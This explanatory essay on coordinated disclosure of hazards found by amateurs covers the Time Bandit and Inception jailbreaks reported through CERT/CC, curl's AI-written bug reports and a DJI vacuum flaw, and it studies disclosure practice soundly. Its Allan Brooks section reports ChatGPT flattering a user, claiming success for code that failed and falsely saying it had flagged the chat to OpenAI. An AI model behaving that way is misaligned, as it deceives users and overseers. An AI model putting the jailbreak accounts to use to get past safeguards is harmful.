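A hobbyist with some knowledge of proteins could have found the same weakness in 2023, because the AI tools were free. But she could not have confirmed it alone, because the screening software belonged to the manufacturers. Placing test orders would have meant trying to buy the genes for a toxin, which could easily have drawn police attention. Horvitz could ask two companies to run the test for him, and Twist's chief executive quickly put him in touch with Diggans. A hobbyist the companies didn't know might have waited much longer for a reply to an email about ricin.

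She would also have lacked his contacts in the White House, the advice of a large company's security department and two years of paid time. She could not have endowed a nonprofit to look after her data. However, most of that time and money went into publishing the work safely in *Science*, which a hobbyist who only wanted the gap closed could have skipped. The first patch took a week or two and needed only the people who maintained the software.

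Her best first contact would have been the biosecurity staff at a large DNA manufacturer, or the industry consortium, which could reach many manufacturers at once. The manufacturers had their own reasons to act and, unlike the software vendors in Schneier's history, acted without any threat of publication. Diggans says he was grateful when Microsoft got in touch, though it is hard to know how much the company's name had to do with that. If nobody replied, she could have tried CERT/CC, since screening programs are software that several companies share, or an FBI coordinator.

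Today she could also go to IBBIS. Alexanian wants it to help people alert those who can fix a problem before publishing their findings, and invited anyone handling similar findings to get in touch. IBBIS might also be able to take custody of a finder's dangerous files.

Someone who found the toxic-molecule problem alone would have had a harder time, because there was no patch to request and no industry group with an obvious duty to respond. She could have written to an arms-control researcher such as Lentzos or to the government. In a June 2024 report, the US Department of Homeland Security recommended safe harbour for people who report such vulnerabilities to the government, according to GZERO Media, but a recommendation would not have protected her.

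## The Time Bandit report and coordinated disclosure

In November 2024, David Kuszmar, a freelance AI researcher, was studying something else when he found a jailbreak in ChatGPT that became known as Time Bandit. He spent weeks trying to get OpenAI to look at it, whereas Eric Horvitz at Microsoft needed only a few introductions to reach the people who could repair DNA screening. Kuszmar knew far more about language models than the potter does, but he had no institution behind him. He finally reached OpenAI through CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC had developed its procedure for ordinary software.

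### Weeks of looking for a contact

Most accounts of the search rely on an interview Kuszmar gave to BleepingComputer, a computer security news site, whose article Digitpatrox reposted as *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*. While doing interpretability research, which examines how AI models reach their answers, he accidentally discovered an odd weakness in the model behind ChatGPT. He then tested it deliberately, which most developers' terms of use forbid, and found that he could get detailed help with weapons, nuclear topics and malicious software.

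The person who found Time Bandit tried OpenAI first but couldn't reach anyone who would take the report. He got a referral to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for OpenAI and other companies, but declined to use it because he thought the flaw and the information it could reveal were too sensitive to file with a third party.

This reason is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had chosen Bugcrowd to receive reports and Kuszmar could have described the problem without attaching any weapons material. But he probably lost little by refusing. OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks when it opened its bounty in April 2023, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. An earlier finder who called himself Amadon had reported through Bugcrowd that ChatGPT would explain how to make a bomb. He learned that this was a model safety problem and didn't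 meet the programme's criteria, according to Security Affairs' *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb*.

Kuszmar then contacted CISA, the FBI and other government agencies, but heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that they showed no interest. It isn't clear which offices he tried, so an FBI weapons coordinator might have responded, but his experience is a bad sign for anyone who plans to rely on a general government inbox. CISA sponsors the notices that CERT/CC publishes, and a one-line referral from CISA to CERT/CC would probably have saved him weeks.

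BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI for him in December and got no reply either. The news site then pointed him to VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for reporting flaws. CERT/CC reached OpenAI with a notification on 16 December, after BleepingComputer already knew about the jailbreak but before the team that could fix it did.

"For weeks, it felt like I was physically being crushed to death," Kuszmar told BleepingComputer. He also described an overwhelming urge to make somebody look at the evidence. A person in that state might easily post everything, and the standard advice doesn't rule it out. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists publishing without the vendor as an option for a finder who can't reach one, and notes that such vendors often become easier to reach after this happens once or twice. Kuszmar kept looking for a private way to report the jailbreak,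 which was the better choice because the jailbreak still worked and anyone with a browser could have used it.

Kuszmar had to learn about VINCE from a journalist. Reporting is slightly easier today because the shared FLARE-AI form can send a report straight to VINCE, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

### How coordination works for ordinary software

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

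Suppose a student finds that strangers can log in to a popular home router without a password. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and the centre's related guidance would take her through roughly these steps.

1. She tells the manufacturer which model has the problem and how to reproduce it. Before reporting, she checks that she hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement that covers it.

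2. If the manufacturer doesn't answer, she asks CERT/CC for help. It typically replies within 24 to 48 hours.

3. CERT/CC carries out triage. Its staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They may refuse because the flaw is minor, the product has few users, the evidence is thin or they are short of time.

4. CERT/CC contacts the manufacturer and any other company whose products may have the same flaw. It passes on the student's name unless she asks it not to. It may also tell trusted experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure.

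5. The manufacturer reproduces the problem, then writes and tests a patch. It can ask for more time if it needs it.

6. CERT/CC or the manufacturer gives the flaw a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CERT/CC sends a draft notice to the student, the manufacturer and companies that build the router's software into their own products.

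7. Everyone publishes on the agreed day, and owners install the patch. If there is no patch, CERT/CC normally publishes anyway, and owners can at least unplug the router.

The embargo depends on everyone's consent. CERT/CC tells finders that they own their information and may publish it whenever they like, although the centre has the final say over its own notices.

CERT/CC's normal embargo is 45 days, a rule it announced on a security mailing list in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). According to Government Technology, Russ Cooper, who ran another mailing list, said people had long suspected the centre of sharing what it knew only with vendors. At the other extreme, the company SecurityFocus practised full disclosure and often posted working attacks while people were still trying to contact the vendor. Cooper thought the new rule was close to his own middle position. He also said many supposed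 discoveries were old flaws or misread test results, which is one reason triage comes first.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends its 45-day deadline against calls for a shorter period or complete secrecy. Large organisations already find 45 days tough, so a shorter period wouldn't realistically help. Under complete secrecy, finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they must publish everything to force the vendor to act. The deadline therefore gives frustrated finders like Kuszmar a reason to wait.

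CERT/CC can change the publication date. It will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

### Publication on day 45

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) appeared on 30 January, 45 days after the centre notified OpenAI. CERT/CC had reproduced the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT had deleted the offending request, flagged it as a rule violation, and then answered it.

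According to the note, OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. A company spokesperson thanked Kuszmar and said that OpenAI was constantly working to make its models more robust while keeping them useful. But SC Media reported that BleepingComputer had found the jailbreak still working that morning, and OpenAI would not commit to a date for a full fix. Both accounts can be true because "mitigated" could mean only that OpenAI had made the jailbreak harder to use. Someone who read only the note would have been too optimistic about the fix.

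CERT/CC was right to publish a note, because OpenAI had ignored both a finder and a news site until a coordinator stepped in, and other users had an interest in knowing that. The amount of detail is harder to defend. The note and the press coverage both explained the method well enough for a reader to try it while it still worked. In the router case, such details help owners protect themselves, but ChatGPT's users had no fix to install and no device to disconnect.

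When CERT/CC declines a report, it recommends that the finder make a limited disclosure without a full working demonstration. By that standard, a much shorter note giving the product, the kind of harm, the dates and OpenAI's response would have been enough.

One argument for publishing the longer version is that other developers could use it to test their own models. Kuszmar had tried the jailbreak on Google's Gemini with limited success, so other developers had reason to test. But CERT/CC could have told Google privately, as its policy allows, and the note names OpenAI as the only company notified. The details probably did little extra harm, because criminals already traded jailbreaks on forums. Publishing such details would be much more dangerous with a stronger jailbreak or a more capable model.

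### Two jailbreaks and eight developers

Kuszmar soon reported a second jailbreak, Inception, which worked on chatbots from eight developers. Jacob Liddle reported a different one that worked on chatbots from seven of the eight. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording on every chatbot it affected. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April, covers both and records when CERT/CC told each company.

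| Developer | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | Not among those notified | – | None |

X had about a third as long as OpenAI to respond. CERT/CC lists Microsoft's Copilot as vulnerable to both jailbreaks but gives no date for notifying Microsoft, which may have heard some other way. Kuszmar or Liddle could hardly have done better alone, given how long Kuszmar took to reach a single company. Even so, an experienced coordinator needed a month to work through a list of seven well-known developers.

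CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services, but the only statement in the note is from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CERT/CC recorded that it had received none from the other six companies it notified. They may have acted without commenting, but a reader can't tell which chatbots were safer by the end of April than in March.

DeepSeek disputed part of the report in its statement. The company said that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it received were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that nothing had leaked. It considered the rest a traditional jailbreak, not a weakness in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. So the report had apparently treated some invented text as a leak, though the jailbreak itself was real. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the two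 jailbreaks, even though the same note lists it among the affected companies for both.

### Where the procedure fits AI badly

The main problem arises after triage, not in the definitions. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability easily covers a jailbreak. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts that definition for systems that learn from data, and it is nearly as broad as the definition of an AI flaw that Longpre and colleagues use.

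A programmer can usually fix a security flaw in a router by changing the faulty lines of code, then check that the attack fails. A language model has no lines of code that its developer can change to stop a jailbreak. The developer can train the model to refuse more requests or add a filter that screens them, but either remedy may stop one version of a jailbreak and miss the next, and a model that refuses too much annoys people with innocent questions. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that flaws in machine learning differ enough from ordinary software flaws to need a separate framework, which it calls Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

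When OpenAI improves a filter, every ChatGPT user gets the new version at once, whereas many router owners never install a patch. The embargo can therefore end early if a hosted chatbot's fix works. It is hard to know whether a fix works, however, and in January 2025 outsiders found out by trying the jailbreak again.

Disclosure is also harder to coordinate when several products share a flaw. When a software flaw appears in many products, the cause is often a shared component, and its maintainer can write one patch for everybody. Most of the eight chatbots ran on different models, so no single patch could repair them all, and the companies might finish at different times. If CERT/CC waits for the slowest company, the others' users learn nothing for months, but if it publishes when the fastest is ready, it exposes users of the chatbots that are still unrepaired. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated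 Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a paper by 34 specialists that calls for reporting and coordination systems built for AI, but whoever ran those systems would still have to choose when to publish.

DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta have also released open-weight models. Developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so delaying publication until there is a fix doesn't work for those copies. This matters less because someone with a downloaded model often doesn't need a jailbreak. heise online points out that instructions for removing the restrictions from Meta's Llama were already on the internet. Keeping one jailbreak secret therefore gives little protection for these models, and it matters more what a model could help with once its restrictions are gone.

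People also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Kuszmar spoke of horror and dismay. CERT/CC called the two April jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought their reach across so many products raised the risk. DeepSeek saw a routine problem. These judgements matter because CERT/CC uses severity scores to decide which reports to accept, and generally declines those that score low. It scores reports with CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws that focuses on damage to computer systems and the organisations that depend on them. CVSS suits the router much better than a chatbot whose answers might help someone hurt a stranger, and scales made for jailbreaks came later.

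CERT/CC's low rating was reasonable given the evidence it had. Chatbots had many known jailbreaks, and neither the centre nor BleepingComputer reported asking a weapons expert whether the answers were correct. In Amadon's case, the news site TechCrunch did ask an explosives expert, who confirmed that the instructions could produce a bomb. The danger of a jailbreak depends on how much harmful help the model can give once its safeguards are bypassed, so the same jailbreak should be rated higher as models improve.

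In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a later essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Kuszmar (2026) describes exploits that worked on nearly all major language models. He concludes that the whole industry has a security problem, and he wants companies to slow deployment, become more transparent and support large-scale safety research before building these systems further into society. Coordinated disclosure can't do much with such a broad claim. It gives each company a description of a particular flaw and time to repair it, but 45 days is too short for an industry to change its deployment schedule.

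Providing evidence is another problem for amateurs. CERT/CC gives low priority to reports that lack a working demonstration, and for the potter this could mean sending a weapon recipe through an online form. If she first describes the problem only in general terms and asks how to send the transcript safely, her report may wait longer.

The policy on serious threats also needs adjusting for weapons. CERT/CC publishes such threats sooner because router owners can act on the warning. If the public can't defend against a misuse pathway, early publication mainly informs attackers, so greater danger becomes a reason to keep the method secret for longer. CERT/CC has the discretion to do this, since its policy says it might not publish every flaw.

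### The chance that somebody else finds it

An embargo gives the developer time only while the flaw stays secret, and others may find it too. Suppose they find it independently, at random times, on average once every six months (182.5 days). The chance that nobody finds it on a given day is then about 99.45%, and the chance that nobody finds it for 45 days is 0.9945⁴⁵, or about 78%.

The general formula for the chance that nobody else has found the flaw is

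e^(−t/m)

where t is the length of the wait, m is the average gap between discoveries and e is about 2.718. After a year t is twice m, so the chance is e^(−2), or about 14%. The result depends heavily on m, which nobody knows for any real jailbreak. The rates in this table are invented.

| Average gap between discoveries | Still secret after 45 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
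| One month | 23% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| Six months | 78% | 61% | 14% |
| Five years | 98% | 95% | 82% |

The time a finder spends looking for a contact also gives other people a chance to find the flaw. Kuszmar found Time Bandit in November, 16 to 45 days before CERT/CC notified OpenAI, so 61 to 90 days passed between his discovery and publication. If other people were finding it at the six-month rate, the chance that nobody else had done so by 30 January was between 61% and 72%. The chance would have been 78% if OpenAI had accepted his report on the day he found the flaw and CERT/CC had published 45 days later.

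Most people who find a jailbreak don't want to build a weapon. If one finder in ten is malicious and discoveries come every six months, a malicious person finds the flaw every five years on average, and the bottom row of the table applies. The chance that no malicious person has found it after a year is then 82%. But finders who mean no harm often post what they find, and a single post reveals the flaw to everyone.

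The model also assumes that discoveries are independent and come at a steady rate. But people copy each other's ideas, and a popular post about one trick can send thousands of users looking for similar ones, so discoveries probably come in bursts. Kuszmar and Liddle reported different jailbreaks that each worked on nearly every major chatbot, close enough together for CERT/CC to publish them in one note. That suggests several people were searching in the same places.

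The 14% does not by itself justify publishing early, because publication immediately ends any chance of secrecy and should bring some benefit in return. In the router case, it lets owners protect themselves from attackers who may already know about the flaw. With a chatbot, the main benefit is pressure on a developer that was warned and did nothing. The finder can apply much of that pressure by publishing the dates and the company's response while withholding the method. A 45-day deadline makes sense for that first, limited announcement. The method should stay private until the developer has a fix that outsiders have tested, or until someone else has made the method public.

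## Allan Brooks and the problem of false alarms

David Kuszmar spent weeks trying to get someone to look at a real jailbreak. In May 2025, a few months after CERT/CC published his finding, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived on the outskirts of Toronto, began warning people that he had discovered mathematics that could take down the internet. He was as sincere as Kuszmar, but his discovery wasn't real. He had come to believe in it during 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT over 21 days.

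### How the belief formed

Brooks later gave his transcript to the New York Times, whose investigation DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. The conversation began on 6 May, when his eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi and he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. When they moved on to physics, Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

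Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the newspaper, thought the replies changed at that point from fairly accurate to flattering. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy. It comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's answers and tend to prefer the ones that praise them. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering version of ChatGPT the month before.

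Brooks had doubts from the first night. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world. Over the next few days, Brooks and ChatGPT worked out a theory in which numbers emerge over time, and ChatGPT suggested uses for it in logistics, astronomy and cryptography.

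Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to attack the encryption that protects payments and private messages. The first programs were real, but when they made little headway, ChatGPT reported success anyway. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, reviewed the formulas and programs for the newspaper and found neither persuasive. He said that language models often cheat when asked for code to verify something. Brooks had not finished high school and had no way to tell that this had happened.

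Given what he believed, Brooks acted responsibly. He wrote to computer security professionals and to government agencies, including the National Security Agency, which protects the US government's most sensitive networks. He phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down his message. ChatGPT drafted the written warnings and advised him to call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. Only a mathematician at an American federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others hadn't replied because his findings were so serious.

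### Why fifty reality checks failed

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. The number of checks made no difference, because an answer is evidence only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Statisticians express this as a ratio:

chance of this answer if the claim is true ÷ chance of this answer if the claim is false

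The new odds that a claim is true are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. If ChatGPT would have reassured Brooks whether or not the mathematics worked, the ratio was 1, and its fifty reassurances left the odds unchanged. An expert who endorses 90% of sound claims and 5% of unsound ones has a ratio of 18, so a single endorsement from her would have multiplied the odds by 18.

In late May, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the discovery could be a hallucination, and it replied that the work was sound. He then described the project to Google's Gemini, which he used at his job, and Gemini put the chance that the discovery was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which reversed its answer after a long exchange and said the discovery was false.

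Gemini may have been no more reliable than ChatGPT. The New York Times fed parts of the conversation to versions of Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined it. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that starting a new conversation helped Brooks more than switching chatbots did. Gemini received the whole story in one message instead of building it up piece by piece. A new chat with ChatGPT might not have worked as well, because ChatGPT had recently begun to draw on earlier conversations by default.

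Gemini also hadn't checked the mathematics. It assessed only a description, so its answer mostly reflected how rarely such stories are true. The answer was enough to end Brooks's false belief, but Gemini might have rejected a real discovery just as firmly.

Illness may not fully explain what happened. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but the therapist who began treating Brooks in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Several of his friends also came to believe in the discovery, though they had not spent 300 hours with the chatbot as he had.

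### The report that ChatGPT never sent

Once Brooks realised what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to know. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to be reporting itself (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). It told Brooks that it would escalate the conversation immediately and that "multiple critical flags" had gone to OpenAI for human review. Futurism reports that when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT described an internal alert that the conversation had supposedly set off.

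None of it was true, because ChatGPT had no way to send such a report. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't.

Someone who finds a hazard in a chat is likely to tell the chatbot about it. If she believes the chatbot has passed on her report, she may never contact a person. She should treat the report as sent only when the company confirms it outside the chat.

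Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. Nolan reports that most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, including advice on personalisation settings, and that nobody passed the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. One reply, which seemed to come from a human, acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks had raised a false alarm about encryption that month, but his report about ChatGPT correctly identified a flaw, and it too was almost lost. OpenAI later said that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

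### What worthless reports cost curl

The people who ignored Brooks's emails may have had good reasons. The maintainers of curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, have documented unusually well what it is like to receive reports of security flaws. Curl has many billions of installations, and a small team led by Daniel Stenberg checks the reports.

The curl project opened a bug bounty in April 2019. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. The share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted AI-written reports, and Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

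Some of these reports were entirely fictional. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. He thought many of the senders believed they were helping, which puts them in much the same position as Brooks.

In July 2025, after eight worthless reports had arrived in a week, Stenberg wrote that every report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. Those eight reports would have taken between 12 and 96 hours of work in total, and some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl. Crude reports could be rejected in a few minutes, but the ones that took the most time were long, polished and wrong, and AI had made those easy to produce.

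When he closed the bounty, Stenberg repeated that the project would ban and publicly ridicule people who sent AI-written junk. His exasperation is understandable, but a threat of ridicule deters a sincere, nervous finder more than it deters someone who can open a new account the next week.

The worthless reports have since almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the confirmed share was back to 15 or 16% by April 2026. Ending the bounty probably helped a little, but it can't be the main reason, because the number of reports went up. People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. The more likely reason is that the AI tools got better.

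The curl team now gets too many good reports. Stenberg describes more than one a day in May (Willison 2026, *The pressure*) and later counts about ten a day (Stenberg 2026, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). People have told him to ignore anything written with AI. He answers in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg 2026) that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent, and that ignoring the real flaws among them would leave curl's users exposed.

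Finders still overstate the problems they report. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in three. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about. Stenberg writes that finders almost never understate a problem. Leahy similarly overrated his copy of GPT-2.

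In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that since 26 October the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time. That is a reasonable trade for minor software flaws, but nobody could handle weapon recipes this way.

### One real report in a hundred

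Even a careful reviewer can pass on mostly false alarms. Suppose an office receives 1,000 warnings about dangerous AI capabilities, of which 10 are real. Its reviewer passes 90% of the real warnings and only 5% of the false ones to her boss. Her boss then receives 9 real warnings and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the warnings he sees are real.

The result depends mainly on how many of the incoming warnings are real. The same reviewer would get these results with different piles:

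| Real warnings per 1,000 | Real ones passed | False ones passed | Share of passed warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 135 | 43 | 76% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The top two rows roughly match the share of security reports that curl confirmed in good years and in 2025. Nobody has published the equivalent share for emails to the NSA about broken encryption, but in May 2025 it was probably closer to the bottom row.

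A second reviewer who is equally good and makes her mistakes independently would cut the 59 warnings to about 8 real ones and 2 or 3 false ones, but would also lose another real warning. However, two tired people reading the same polished text may well be fooled by the same things.

The time needed to find each real warning rises too. If four people spend an hour on every report, finding a real one takes about 27 hours of work when 15% are real, 80 hours when 5% are and 400 hours when 1% are. At the 1% rate, an office that threw away all 1,000 warnings unread would be right 990 times and save 4,000 hours, but it would miss all ten real ones and might never find out.

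A finder can't conclude much from silence. Brooks heard almost nothing because his claim looked like many others, and Kuszmar heard nothing for weeks about a jailbreak that worked. ChatGPT had no evidence for its explanation that experts were too alarmed to answer.

Security agencies could receive a very large number of mistaken warnings. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, though the estimate might not have included Brooks. Most of them will never write to a security agency, but if one in a thousand sent a single warning, agencies would receive 560.

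### The credibility trap

A reviewer can usually test a claim about curl by running some code. Warnings about information hazards are harder to check because a responsible finder leaves out the details that would prove her right, so someone who has found nothing can write the same message.

Ahmed Amer, who describes himself as a professional safety tester, faced this problem on LessWrong, a forum where members often discuss AI risk. He announced a jailbreak that he said worked on many companies' models, but withheld the method because he considered it an information hazard. He admitted that the post had the air of "trust me, I found something big but can't tell you what". He offered to share the details privately with researchers and said he had already written to various security inboxes.

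The moderators rejected the post. Their standard notice explained that they receive several case studies of chatbot conversations a day, that the writers are usually wrong about how new or interesting their findings are, and that the moderators had not necessarily looked at this one in detail. In effect, they judged the post by the usual quality of such submissions. They had little choice given the volume, but the decision doesn't show whether Amer's jailbreak worked.

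Amer's credentials weren't enough to get his claim believed, and more adjectives wouldn't have helped. Publishing the method would have, but it would also have given the method to everyone. The best option for a finder is to let one suitable person check the claim in private, as Amer offered to do, though a forum's moderators are rarely the right people for this. A finder can also make a smaller claim. A developer can check "This chatbot gave me what looks like weapon instructions on Tuesday evening" much more easily than "I can defeat every safeguard in the industry".

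### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they were keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

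Brooks told the NSA, in essence, that an AI system had helped find mathematics that threatened encryption. A real warning could be summarized in much the same way, so an official who deleted every email on that subject would have been right about Brooks but would also have deleted a real warning.

The companies had support that Brooks lacked. Two teams had found weaknesses independently, and the NSA had issued its own warning on 2 December, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, would not name the algorithms but told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so its confirmation was not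 fully independent. Both companies also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they believed the weaknesses were real.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced the credibility trap too, and got out of it by showing the evidence to officials who could vouch for them in public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the mixed messages that week. On Monday, Anthropic published an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards. On Wednesday, the NSA called for immediate upgrades but also joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how bad the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. By Saturday, an American official was assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food.

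Withholding the names of the algorithms was probably still right, because Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the algorithms are in use now and will take time to replace. But when a trusted source gives a vague warning, people may guess something worse than the truth.

AI models can now find real weaknesses in cryptography. This changes how an official should treat the next email like Brooks's, even though his own formulas are as flawed as before. A larger share of such warnings may be true than in May 2025, but the news could also inspire many mistaken ones, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

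### Checks an amateur can make

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a LessWrong post for people in Brooks's position, recommends that they check their findings even when they feel certain, because far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs. Some checks carry little risk of spreading a hazard.

- Start a fresh session. The finder switches off the chatbot's memory, opens a new chat and describes the claim in a few neutral sentences, as if a stranger had made it. She leaves out the method and asks for the likeliest reason the claim is wrong.

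- Try a different company's model. This worked for Brooks, but a model that calls every surprising claim false is as useless as one that calls them all true. She can test it by describing a surprising result that experts have recently confirmed, in the same style. If the model dismisses that too, its opinion of her own claim isn't worth much.

- Run a known-answer test. Brooks could have asked a friend to pick a random six-digit number, encrypt it with ordinary software and send him only the scrambled file. If his method worked, he could have read out the number. The chance of a lucky guess is one in a million, and the friend never needs to see the method. The chatbot must not mark the test, because ChatGPT had been marking its own work all along.

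- Find one qualified reader. The finder can describe the claim in general terms and ask what result would convince her, then try to produce it. The mathematician who asked Brooks for proof was offering him roughly this, and it was the most useful reply he got.

The known-answer test works much better for some claims than for others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. An attack that only somewhat weakens encryption is harder to judge and often needs experts. A finder who fails the six-digit test has therefore not broken the encryption, though she might conceivably have weakened it. Even professionals ask experts to check their work. Before publishing an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, Anthropic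 consulted academics to confirm its findings and sent the attack to the scheme's designers.

The potter can't use most of these checks, because she can't safely test a weapon recipe or ask other chatbots for it. She can still ask in a fresh session, without pasting any of the text, how often chatbots get technical chemistry wrong and who handles such reports. After that, she needs the qualified reader.

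She only has to report that the chatbot produced the text, not prove that the chemistry works. The developer can check her report if it keeps records of her chats. She can give the date, the time and her account name, and leave the recipe out of the email.

She should write the email herself and keep it short. In its disclosure policy, the curl project asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-written explanations, and a standard report form can speed triage further. Three or four sentences are enough to explain what she saw, which checks she made and what she doesn't know. Admitting that she can't judge the chemistry will probably help her, since few people who send mistaken warnings will admit such limits.

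## The robot vacuum owner and the law on accidental access

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a French software engineer in Barcelona, found that the login for his new DJI Romo robot vacuum also gave him access to about 7,000 other people's vacuums in 24 countries, including their cameras and microphones. He had wanted to steer his own vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Unlike Allan Brooks, who couldn't prove his discovery because it was false, Azdoufal could prove his within minutes, but his proof included data from thousands of strangers' homes.

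Azdoufal is a borderline amateur. He runs AI for a holiday rental company and says he isn't a security professional, but he used to work in cybersecurity, according to *French programmer says he accidentally hacked 7000 robot vacuums* (Forster, 2026). Still, he was tinkering at home with a vacuum he had bought, and no employer or oversight body was involved.

### A server flaw and a coding assistant

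Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to work out how DJI's phone app communicated with the company's servers, and then built his own app. He was steering the vacuum within an hour, according to TBPN Digest's *Sammy Azdoufal found a master key in his DJI vacuum* (2026), a summary of an interview. He then wanted the vacuum to make a crying sound when its battery ran low, so he asked the server for the battery level and got readings from thousands of machines.

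The server checked that he was a DJI customer but not which machines were his. The Romo went on sale with this elementary mistake despite having three security certifications, which DJI lists in *Security and Continuous Improvement*. Only DJI could correct the mistake, so a private report to DJI was the natural first step.

His other finding was that an AI assistant had made this kind of work quick and easy. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* warns that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit software flaws, and Lichtenberg (2026) repeats the warning in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. Azdoufal's case is weak evidence for this, since he used to work in cybersecurity and could probably have done the same job by hand, only more slowly. But the speed matters too, because if acting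 on a whim about a game controller takes an hour instead of a week, more people will try such things and more of them will stumble on something they shouldn't be able to see.

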